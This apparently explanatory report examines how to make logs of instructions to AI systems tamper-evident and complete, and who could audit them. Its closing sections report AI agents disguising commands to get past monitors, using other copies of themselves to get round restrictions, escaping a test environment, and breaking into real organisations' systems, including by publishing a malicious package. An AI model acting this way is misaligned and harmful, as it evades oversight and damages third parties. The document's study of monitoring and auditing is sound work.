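Crosby and Wallach's version, the history tree, can generate these proofs as the log grows. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when another machine produced the signatures. Even on 2009 hardware, that would have been fast enough to log the instructions given by people at a large company.

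Crosby and Wallach also insist that a log is tamper-evident only if people audit it. If the custodian knows that nobody will check a recent entry or root, it can tamper with it undetected. They ask everyone who submits an entry to pass the resulting root to auditors immediately, and they assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. An AI company that stored its instructions in a Merkle tree but shared the roots with nobody could change the log undetected, just as it could with a text file.

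### Witnesses against two versions of the log

A custodian who publishes roots can still cheat by keeping two logs. The custodian might show the regulator a log that omits an order and show the board another that includes it. Each log would pass every consistency check against its own earlier roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their specification and leave the remedy to other work.

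Readers discover the two versions when they compare roots. If the custodian has signed both roots, the signatures prove that it issued conflicting histories. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* points out that the lie is also hard to end, because a reader who has accepted the false version will demand that every later root be consistent with it. The custodian therefore has to maintain two logs indefinitely and always show each reader the same one.

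Independent witnesses can do the comparison routinely. Each witness stores the last root it received, requests a consistency proof when a new one arrives, and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. Readers reject roots without enough signatures. With five witnesses and a requirement of four signatures, any two accepted roots share at least three signers, so the custodian would have to corrupt three of the five witnesses to get two conflicting histories accepted.

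The choice of witnesses matters as much as the number. Haber and Stornetta proposed using the document's hash to select them at random from a large pool, so that a forger cannot choose accomplices. If half the pool were corrupt and the scheme required 20 witnesses, a forger would need to try about a million versions of a document to get one whose witnesses were all accomplices. Few organisations would be suitable to witness an AI company's log, so a fixed group is more realistic. It could include a regulator, an outside auditor, a university and a rival developer, provided that no single person could put pressure on most of them. The witnesses would sign only hashes, so even the rival would see nothing confidential.

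### How Certificate Transparency works on the web

Certificate Transparency, the public logging of website certificates, uses these methods on a large scale. Companies called certification authorities issue these certificates, which are signed statements that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) traces the system to a hack in 2011, when attackers used the keys of the Dutch authority DigiNotar to issue hundreds of certificates. With such a certificate, an attacker who can intercept traffic can impersonate a site.

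An authority now submits each new certificate to logs, which are Merkle trees run by several independent organisations. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is its operator's promise to include the certificate. The browser checks for these timestamps when it connects to the site. Website owners, or services they hire, watch the logs for certificates they did not request. Anyone with a timestamp can later request an inclusion proof from the log, and if the log can't provide one, that is evidence that the operator broke its promise.

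SecurityWeek reported that in September 2015 the system's logs were found to contain a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested, issued by Symantec, then a certification authority. Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) describes how Google, after a few minutes with the public logs, found more that Symantec's inquiry had missed. Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, as well as 2,458 for domains that had never been registered.

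Google could also make Symantec respond, because it controlled the Chrome browser. It required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016, and threatened that Chrome might otherwise warn users away from the affected sites. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) then announced the gradual removal of trust in Symantec's system. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* records how Chrome carried this out. Certificates issued before June 2016, when the logging requirement began, were among the first to lose trust.

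Browsers now put the same pressure on all certificate authorities. Chrome requires logging for every certificate issued after 30 April 2018, according to MDN's *Certificate Transparency*, a reference page for web developers. Keeler (2025), in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, announced a similar rule for Firefox, which essentially requires two signed timestamps. A certificate that browsers reject is almost worthless to a website, so authorities have a strong commercial reason to log every certificate they sell.

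Even a sound log doesn't ensure that anyone acts on what it records, as Cloudflare's own case shows. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service. Fina attributed them to internal testing. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare did not act until September 2025, after outsiders had raised the alarm. Cloudflare runs a service that alerts its customers to such certificates, but its system did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, and its staff could not keep up with the alerts. Cloudflare also calls the discovery lucky, because most programs that use 1.1.1.1 don't check whether certificates are logged, so Fina could have left these out of the logs.

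An AI company could copy the browser rule by having the servers that run its models reject any instruction without a receipt from an outside log. But browser makers are mostly separate from certification authorities, whereas an AI company controls both the instructions and the servers. Certificates are also public, so Google could recognise its own name in a list. An outside log of confidential instructions would probably contain only hashes, so someone with access to the text would still have to read it to find an improper instruction.

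### A design for AI agents, with its costs

*Agent Flight Recorder* combines most of these methods in a working prototype. Whenever an agent uses a tool, the recorder writes an event, links it to the previous one in a hash chain, and adds it to a batch. When the batch is full, usually at 100 events, the recorder builds a Merkle tree over it. It then combines the tree's root, Mₜ, with the result from the previous batch:

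Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

The recorder posts Rₜ to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain, so that outsiders can check it without first agreeing on whom to trust. The details of each event stay off the blockchain in encrypted storage. Each event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events can receive three keys. This works when the operator cooperates, but anyone who gets the key for a whole batch can read every event in it.

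The median time to record an event was about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for an unprotected log. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. The slowest 1 percent of events took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to sign a transaction at the end of each batch. A commercial version could do that in the background. As with Aegis, the delay is negligible compared with a language model's response time.

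Posting one root for every 100 events would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on one of the cheaper networks built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event a second, an intruder would have 100 seconds to rewrite the latest entries before the next root was posted. Posting a root every 10 events would cut that to 10 seconds and raise the cheaper price to about $23. The price depends on the number of roots, so a company that posted one root a minute on the cheaper network would pay about $3.30 a day however many instructions it logged.

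The researchers also tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the final event, which had no successor to reveal the change. Adding Merkle trees made changes to the final event detectable too. Neither method detected a fork, a second history that was internally consistent, until the researchers compared it with the anchored roots. The test edits left the later hashes untouched, but a capable insider could recalculate them and evade the chain at every position, as in the example with COPY and READ.

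Most of the evidence comes from simulated work, with only 38 events from real coding agents, and the researchers did not test the blockchain against simpler forms of anchoring. They accept that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that parties who can agree on an auditor in advance may do better with a transparency log or a time-stamping service. An AI company and its regulator fit that second case fairly well, so an instruction log probably doesn't need a blockchain. *Right to History* (2026) presents PunkGo, a transparency log that applies the structure of Certificate Transparency to agents' actions at the operating-system level.

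Anchoring can't restore lost text. If the custodian destroys the encrypted events and nobody has a copy, the posted roots prove only that a log existed. An operator might also delay posting while it rewrites recent entries, so somebody has to watch for late roots.

### What the proofs leave open

A valid proof shows that an entry hasn't changed since a certain time, but not that it was true when it was written. A false entry produces hashes and proofs as valid as those of a true one, and an intruder who takes over the recording machine can write anything in new entries. Haber and Stornetta similarly point out that a time-stamp is evidence that nobody back-dated a document, but the document may be much older than its stamp. For example, an executive could write a justification in March and log it in June as if it were new.

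Hashes don't identify who wrote an entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* recommends that each human approval carry a cryptographic signature tied to the specific action, because a typed name is weak evidence of who approved it. But a signature shows only that someone used a particular key, which its owner may have lent to an assistant.

The proofs also don't show that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, since an action that bypasses the recorder leaves nothing to hash. An outsider would notice a missing batch, because the next one would refer to a root that nobody could find. But if the chief operating officer's Tuesday edit to the system prompt in the earlier example had never reached the recorder, Wednesday's entries would still form an unbroken chain and every proof would be valid.

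## How could an outsider tell that instructions are missing from the log?

A log is complete if it contains every instruction the system received. Completeness is harder to establish than tamper-evidence, because a conversation that was never recorded leaves no trace in the hashes.

An outsider can't confirm from an agent's log alone that every email it sent had permission. Zhao proves this by comparing two versions of the same month. In one, the agent sent two emails, both with permission, and logged both. In the other, it also sent a third email without permission and left it out of the log. The two logs are identical, including their hashes and signatures, so someone who reads only the log can't tell which version happened. Confirmation requires a record that the audited party doesn't write, such as a mail gateway's log. In one of Zhao's examples, the agent's signed log passes every check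 and lists three emails, but the gateway's log lists four.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether such gaps can be detected in the records of coding agents. An agent's harness, the program that carries out its tool calls, also writes the record of what happened. They added a hash chain to one harness, then altered the harness so that it left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed verification in all 28. Two AI examiners who read the records could not reliably identify the omissions either. One judged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply to be unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest records. The other judged 8 of the 14 to be unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest records.

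Entries also go missing by accident. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, exactly as released, and it lost tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. It rejects some replies from the model, such as those with several tool calls at once, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In tests for *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a log silently lost 9.66 percent of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32 percent when eight did. A company has to fix such faults before a gap in its log can be strong evidence that someone left out or removed an entry on purpose.

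### Making logging a condition of running the model

One way to rule out unlogged instructions is to make the model unusable without the log. This depends on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change what is inside. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which software is running there:

1. When the protected environment starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software and its configuration. This hash is the "measurement".
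2. The chip signs the measurement with a built-in key.
3. The outsider checks the signature against certificates from the chip's manufacturer.
4. The outsider compares the measurement with that of a version that reviewers have examined. Any change to the code would give a different measurement.
5. If both checks succeed, the outsider opens an encrypted channel to the software and sends it the data it needs.

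For an instruction log, that data would be the key that decrypts the model's weights, the learned numbers it needs to run. The reviewed software would write each instruction to the log and wait for confirmation before passing it to the model. A version without the logging step would have a different measurement, so it would never get the key.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a related system that is already running, in which Apple's servers handle AI requests too demanding for a user's own device. Apple publishes the measurement of every production release in a transparency log, and the device encrypts each request so that only servers running a listed release can read it. Apple also photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing it, and a third party observes the checks when the server reaches the data centre. Apple (2026) reports on the company's controls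 for preparing these servers for use in the year to April 2026.

Apple built this system to protect users' privacy, so its transparency log lists software, not prompts. The servers delete each request after answering it, have no general-purpose logging, and receive no information that identifies the user. An instruction log would need the same evidence about which software is running, but that software would have to keep the prompt and the person's identity. It would also matter more who owns the attestation keys. Trail of Bits, a security firm, points out in its review *PCC* (2024) that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns these keys. An AI company that buys its chips from another manufacturer would avoid this problem, but outsiders would then have to trust the manufacturer.

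*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents CORDE, the closest working example of attested logging. CORDE lets users see what an AI service has disclosed about them. The model runs in one protected environment and the log in another. Before anything derived from a user's data can leave the model's environment, the software must record the exact contents, the recipient and the reason, and wait for the log to confirm the entry. Each running copy of the software is also tied to one log, identified by a public key, so the provider can't write to one log and show users another.

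CORDE increased the average task time by only 0.44 percent, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, over 723 tasks on an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. Shiina and colleagues also compared the log with the requests the services had received, and all 13,402 matched one to one.

To turn CORDE into an instruction log, a developer would have to record data when it enters and give the log to someone other than the person who typed the instruction. CORDE's log software holds the key to saved conversations and releases it only to model software that has the right measurement and uses the same log. The developer could apply this rule unchanged to the key to the model's weights.

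Such a system would prove that every instruction reaching that copy of the model is in the log. The proof holds only if the hardware is sound, its manufacturer is honest, and the reviewers understood the software they approved. The model also has to stop if the log does. CORDE reduces that risk by spreading the log over three machines.

Apple and Microsoft already offer AI services in protected environments, but nobody has shown attested logging of instructions on a frontier model. *OpenPcc* (2026) finds Google's system difficult to verify because its software is closed, and describes Anthropic's white paper on the subject as a high-level overview without a deployable implementation. OpenAI's Sai Deep Tetali, who works on using attestation for safety checks that need no routine human access to conversations, calls this "an open area of exploration" in *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Outsiders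 would also need a common format to read different companies' logs, and according to *AI Identity* (2026), no single standard has yet been widely adopted.

### Checking the log against the chips

An auditor could also check whether the log accounts for all the work that the company's chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes this method, called compute accounting, as a way to enforce treaties. A verifier measures how much computation a set of chips performed and checks that the declared uses account for nearly all of it.

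Suppose a company has 1,000 accelerators, the chips that run AI models, and each can produce 1,000 tokens a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so their daily capacity is:

1,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 = 86.4 billion tokens

If the log contains 80 billion tokens, 6.4 billion tokens of capacity, or 7.4 percent, are unaccounted for. The chips may have been idle for part of the day, which is normal when demand varies. But they could also have run a million unlogged sessions of 6,400 tokens each, and an auditor can't tell which happened from the total alone.

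Better measurements would narrow the range. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes on-chip meters that would count clock cycles or other signs of activity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor that could also verify that a chip was idle or offline. If such devices showed that the accelerators were idle for 7 percent of the day, idle time would account for 6.05 billion of the missing tokens. The remaining 352 million would be enough for 55,000 sessions.

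If the auditor overestimates capacity by just 1 percent, 864 million tokens, or 135,000 sessions, will appear to be missing. A model also reads a prompt faster than it writes an answer, so the auditor has to convert the logged tokens into an amount of computation. Even that amount may not match what the chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run declared at 10²⁵ operations that used 1.5 × 10²⁵, because the chips repeated some calculations to save memory.

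Compute accounting can therefore put an upper limit on how much unlogged use took place, and it could expose a secret project that ran thousands of agents. It cannot show that a particular conversation is missing, because a short request like the chief operating officer's nine-word one in the earlier example uses too little compute to be noticed. The method also assumes that the auditor knows about all the chips and can trust the meters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated the method's feasibility as medium in 2025 and estimated the time needed at under a year.

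A sensor that measures the electric current a chip draws could help rule out a secret training run, including one meant to plant a loyalty, but it can't distinguish a logged conversation from an unlogged one, because both are inference (running a trained model). Kimpson (2026) tested such a sensor, which needs no access to the chip's software, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. A statistical model learned the pattern of permitted work, which consisted of idling and inference. It then flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows in which the chip was doing prohibited training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 1,000 chips would produce about 114 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too few to establish a rate. The auditor must also be able to trust the recording of permitted work that the model learns from, because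 a corrupt one can make the monitor fail without warning.

### Re-running a sample of logged requests

Compute accounting assumes that the log's entries are accurate. An auditor can test this by picking entries at random, running the recorded model on each recorded input, and seeing whether it produces the recorded output.

This is difficult because models rarely give exactly the same answer twice. They choose words partly at random, and chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they are handling at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times with the deliberate randomness switched off and got 80 different answers.

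Their method removes most of this variation by using the same seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. For each possible next token i, the model computes a score ℓᵢ. The software adds a random number gᵢ, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, T, and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the i with the largest ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

With the recorded seed, the auditor gets the same values of gᵢ, so if the log is accurate, the rerun can differ only through rounding in the scores. Over 98 percent of tokens then match exactly. Where they differ, the auditor measures how far the recorded token's total falls below the highest total. A small gap is probably due to rounding, while a large one suggests that something other than the recorded model, settings and input produced the text. The check takes less computing time than the original run, because a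 model can process a finished answer three to five times as fast as it can write one.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the method could detect a provider using a compressed copy of a model, with each weight stored in 4 bits. It needed at most 300 tokens to separate compressed from honest runs almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999 (1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance). But on one of the three models, it did poorly at detecting a small change in temperature when the auditor's chips differed in type from the provider's. With matching chips, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. A zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, would give a stronger guarantee, but one recent system took about 2,646 seconds to prove the computation of a single token from a model with 7 billion weights.

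In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues apply the idea to an attacker who controls a company's servers and smuggles out the model's weights inside ordinary-looking answers. An isolated server re-runs a random sample of logged requests, and the security team investigates large discrepancies from the original answers. The researchers estimate that this would make the theft more than 200 times slower.

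False alarms are a problem if the system runs for months. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that 0.40 to 1.75 percent of tokens mismatched in honest runs, depending on the model, and that 41 to 87 percent of honest responses contained at least one mismatch. An alarm triggered by the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' rule classed as dangerous went off for nearly every honest stream of responses. The paper's own method accumulates evidence over many responses and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 percent, provided that the prompts and the system stay like those used to calibrate it. It caught the simpler of two attacks on all four models, after a median of 6 to 14 responses. It did less well against a better-informed attacker, especially on two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part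 of their network for each token.

The main limitation of re-running is that it depends on the log. Rinberg and colleagues assume a trusted log of every input, output and seed, so their method can't find a conversation that the log doesn't contain. It might detect that part of a recorded conversation is missing. Suppose the log had omitted the chief operating officer's edit on Tuesday and recorded that Wednesday's agents worked under the old system prompt. An auditor who re-ran the session with the old prompt might find that the model was unlikely to clear the warnings, in which case the recorded tokens would score badly. How reliably this would work for one missing sentence is unknown, because Karvonen and colleagues changed the model's settings in their tests but not the prompts.

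The chance of catching a false entry also depends on how many sessions auditors re-run. If 1 in 1,000 entries is false, about 3,000 random re-runs give a 95 percent chance of including at least one, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A sample that size would probably miss a single false entry among millions, so auditors would also want to re-run every session that led to a high-risk action.

Karvonen and colleagues have released working code, but the published tests cover open models with at most 32 billion weights. To check a frontier model, an auditor would need its weights and people's prompts, so the auditor would have to re-run the model on the company's premises or in a protected environment. Outsiders would also have to trust the checking software.

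### Numbered entries and second records

A simpler defence is to number each user's entries consecutively, as CORDE does. When a user requests their entries, the log signs the number of the latest entry, n, together with a random value the user has just supplied, which proves that the answer is not an old one. The user can then detect missing entries by checking that every number from 1 to n is present.

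Numbering can also reveal gaps in the log. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a prototype that signs a statement for each successive stretch of the log, and its tests cover both missing entry numbers and missing statements. A regulator could require a signed statement every minute, even when nobody gave an instruction, and an alarm could sound when one failed to arrive. Version numbers can similarly reveal missing edits to standing instructions. In the officer's case, Wednesday's entries refer to version 12 of the system prompt. If the log shows who wrote version 11 but not version 12, an auditor knows that an edit is missing, even though every hash is valid.

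But numbering covers only the instructions that reach the component that assigns the numbers. To detect any others, an auditor needs a second record made by a separate system. Dai and colleagues kept one outside the harness, at the points where messages pass to and from the model and where the agent acts on its surroundings. They compared the two records to find entries the harness had omitted, which appeared only in the outside record, and entries it had invented, which appeared only in its own. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself.

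An outsider can tell only if a second party sees the traffic and keeps its own record of it. Witnesses who sign a log's Merkle roots can confirm that nobody has rewritten its history, but they can't tell what the company left out. Zhao's proof also requires the second party to be accurate and outside the control of whoever is being audited. A gateway run by engineers who report to the chief operating officer would be a weak check on that officer. A cloud company that owns the servers, or an outside body that issues the permissions the servers need to act, would be a better one.

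A gap in the log shows only that something is missing. Shiina and colleagues acknowledge that users may be unable to tell concealment from a crash, and they make the provider responsible for keeping the records available. A sensible rule for an instruction log would give the company a fixed time to explain each gap and count unexplained gaps against it. Otherwise the company would face no penalty for losing records.

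### Copies of the weights and helpful-only models

This evidence covers only machines the auditor knows about. Someone running a copy of the weights on another computer would leave no gap in the numbering and use none of the metered chips. Anyone who claims a log is complete should therefore state what it covers, for example "every instruction given to this model on these servers in March". If the developer has published a model's weights, nobody can claim that a log covers all its uses.

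A company can broaden its claim by keeping a register of every copy of the model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed hashes of the weights and checks on where a model came from at each stage of its development, mainly to stop someone replacing a sound model with a poisoned one. The same hashes would let an auditor confirm which model each server had loaded. An auditor could use the register to check that the listed copies are where they should be, but not to rule out unlisted copies.

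Encryption would provide stronger evidence. If the weights were readable only inside protected hardware, and only software that writes to the log could get the key, a copied file would be useless. The protection has to begin during training, because an unencrypted copy made before the protection began would remain usable. That is a much larger undertaking than CORDE, which ran a finished model on one chip.

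Helpful-only models need at least the same treatment. A model trained to comply will not refuse an improper order, so auditors must rely more on the log to catch one. Each helpful-only version has its own weights, so it should also have its own checksum, key and place in the register. Re-running entries could help confirm that the log lists the right version. If the log lists the ordinary model for an answer that a helpful-only model wrote, the tokens should fit the ordinary model poorly, since the method can detect even a compressed copy of the same model.

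Further training can also turn an ordinary model into a helpful-only one, so the register has to list training runs as well as finished models. Auditors could then require every run starting from a registered model to end in another registered model or a recorded deletion.

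## Who would read the logs, and would they find anything?

Even a complete, unaltered log restrains nobody unless someone reads it, and a company running tens of thousands of agents produces far more text than its staff could read. The possible readers are an AI model, an internal audit team, an outside assessor, a regulator and the public. They differ in how much they can see and in who can remove them.

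| Reader | What it can see | Who can dismiss it or shut it out |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer | Every session in full, within minutes | Whoever writes its instructions or can switch it off |
| Internal audit team | Potentially every record, and the staff in person | The board |
| Outside assessor | Whatever its contract covers, often for a few months | The company, by ending the contract or not renewing it |
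| Regulator | Whatever the law or the company's consent allows | The government it belongs to |
| Public | Whatever the others publish | Nobody |

In the earlier example, a chief operating officer edited a system prompt on Tuesday, and the edit led an agent to disable a security alert on Wednesday. An AI reviewer could connect the two log entries within minutes if someone had set it up to compare edits with later requests, but it would have no authority to question the officer about the edit. An internal auditor could question the officer and take an evasive answer to the board. An outside assessor would see the entries only if the contract covered that week, and the public would probably hear of them last, if at all.

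### An internal audit team that reports to the board

Internal auditors examine how their own company makes decisions and manages risks, and they report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. Banks and listed companies have had internal audit teams for decades. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out what an AI developer would have to decide to create one.

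The team must decide whether to examine the models themselves, the controls around them, or the way leaders make decisions. An instruction log would be useful for the last two. Auditors of the controls would test whether the log captures the sessions it should and whether anyone acts on alerts. Auditors of decisions could use the log to see who overrode a safety check before a release. Gomez and colleagues warn that audits of decision-making can become disconnected from what happens on the machines. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies, but it left known flaws unpatched before its 2017 data breach. Log entries would make gaps between policy and practice easier to spot, because an auditor could compare a policy that requires two approvals with the approvals people actually gave.

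The company also has to decide whether employees or an outside firm should audit the logs. Employees know its systems and can read sensitive records without taking them off the premises, but outsiders may not trust the company to audit itself. Engineers who join the audit team might also have to check controls they built, unless the company makes them wait. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but the company would have to share its most sensitive data with that firm, which might also be trying to sell it consulting services.

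Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists for particular audits and the most sensitive material can stay with insiders. Their example is a 2025 review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR relied mainly on the company's responses to a list of detailed assumptions and did not inspect the underlying evidence. This approach would work badly for an instruction log, because whether a request was improper often depends on its exact wording, and a specialist who saw only a summary could not judge that.

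Auditors usually examine high-risk areas about once a year. At that rate, they might discover a secret loyalty only after the disloyal model had trained its successor. Gomez and colleagues doubt that yearly audits are frequent enough for companies whose models and staff change quickly, noting that Anthropic had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025. A rapid review after an incident takes six to eight weeks. Continuous auditing, in which software checks records as they arrive, is faster but expensive to set up, and somebody has to oversee the software. It would suit an instruction log well because the entries already share a format.

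Access to logs and code gives auditors the best evidence but also creates the greatest risk of a leak. Gomez and colleagues describe ways to limit that risk, including tiers of access, time limits, caps on how much an auditor can retrieve, and "clean rooms", which are controlled workspaces for viewing sensitive material. These measures don't protect the auditors from the board. Gomez and colleagues also cite an earlier warning from Jonas Schuett that it would be hard to keep auditors truly independent in fast-moving companies led by their founders.

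### Finding ten sessions in a million

Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a day, and in ten of them a person gives an abusive instruction. An AI reviewer reads every session, catches 99 percent of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. The number of flags each day is:

10 × 0.99 + 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 9.9 + 1,000 ≈ 1,010

About ten of the flags, or roughly 1 percent, are real cases of abuse. At ten minutes each, the flags would take 168 hours to check, a day's work for 21 people. Because almost all the flags would be false alarms, the reviewers might start to dismiss them too quickly.

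Anthropic has had a similar problem with the software environments in which it trains models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

Lowering the false alarm rate would help much more than raising the catch rate. If the reviewer caught every abusive session instead of 99 percent of them, it would find one more case every ten days. If it wrongly flagged only 0.01 percent of innocent sessions, the daily total would fall to about 110 flags, which two or three people could check. If a second AI reviewer re-read the original 1,010 flagged sessions with the same error rates, and its errors were unrelated to the first reviewer's, only about one false alarm would remain alongside the ten real cases.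 In practice, two models trained on similar data would probably misjudge many of the same sessions.

Companies may be a long way from checking every flag. Anthropic's monitors, described earlier, flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. If 1 percent of those flags were real and people picked 50 at random, they would find one real case every two weeks on average. They would find more by starting with the most serious flags, if the software ranks them well.

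Random reading is a simpler method, and nobody can word an instruction to avoid it. If reviewers read 1 percent of all sessions, each abusive session has a 99 percent chance of escaping. The probability of reading at least one of n abusive sessions is therefore 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| Abusive sessions | Chance of reading at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 300 | 95% |

These figures hold only if reviewers recognise abuse whenever they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of 50 abusive sessions falls to 22 percent.

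Reading logs at random is much better at catching repeated abuse than a single abusive instruction. An executive who gave one abusive instruction every working day would have a 39 percent chance of being caught within ten weeks, while someone who needed only one instruction would almost certainly escape detection.

Sampling one percent of sessions also spends most of the reviewers' effort on people who could do little harm. At a million sessions a day, reviewers would read 10,000. If 500 people at the company can change a model's training or its system prompts, and each writes to agents 20 times a day, they also produce 10,000 messages. For about the same effort, reviewers could read everything typed by the people who could do the most damage. They could still sample everyone else's sessions lightly, in case an executive borrowed an assistant's account.

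### What companies review now

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was using GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time, to monitor 99.9 percent of its internal coding agents' traffic. The monitor receives the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. More serious cases go to human reviewers within 30 minutes. OpenAI had caught agents disguising commands to get past monitors, calling other copies of themselves to get round restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. It had found no sabotage or scheming.

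The unmonitored traffic, less than 0.1 percent, came mainly from custom or local set-ups. That gap may be minor when the aim is to catch misbehaving agents, but it matters more for catching misbehaving staff, because a person with something to hide can choose to work from a custom set-up. In a company with a million sessions a day, 0.1 percent would be 1,000 sessions.

OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every case its employees had independently reported, as well as some they hadn't. This is a fairly weak test, since employees report only what they notice. It would be weaker still as a test for abuse by staff, who are unlikely to report themselves. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system during a three-week stress test.

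Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of its internal coding agents after the fact, and by the end of August 2026 it had extended these reviews to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

These systems monitor AI for misbehavior, but they could also be used to detect people who give improper orders. OpenAI found that its models could work around restrictions too readily, especially when the user's request inadvertently encouraged it. To reach that conclusion, someone had to look at what the user had asked for. A company could check the same transcripts again to see whether the user should have made the request. It would have to supply the user's role and duties for this check, and send the results to someone who does not work for that user.

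### The transcripts that Anthropic read late

Stored records can contain serious incidents that nobody has noticed. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed transcripts of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July, it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April.

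Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look.

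In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In a second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so it was available, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

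The transcripts therefore contained both a human mistake and its consequences. Anyone who read one closely could have seen that the prompt ruled out internet access and that the model then used the internet, but nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed for about three months. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests, a few of them in real time, but it generally ran only automated reviews on a sample of test transcripts afterwards. As the calculation above shows, a sample can easily miss a handful of runs.

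The July search missed an incident too. It had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked some that also involved internet access. Staff found these in August while assembling records for METR to examine. They included a fourth intrusion, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In September, Anthropic reported that it had then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar severity.

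Anthropic also changed its mind about what the transcripts meant. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. For the September assessment, researchers re-ran the models from various points in the transcripts and altered the evidence about whether the systems were real. Mythos 5 mostly carried on even when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's statements alone.

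When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old transcripts, one that read the models' reasoning made much the same mistake. It accepted their reasoning that the environment was simulated, so it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. A person could deliberately mislead an AI reviewer in the same way. For example, an executive who wanted a security alert disabled could add that the request was part of an approved exercise. A reviewer that checked this claim against a separate record of approved exercises would be harder to fool than one that judged only whether the claim sounded reasonable.

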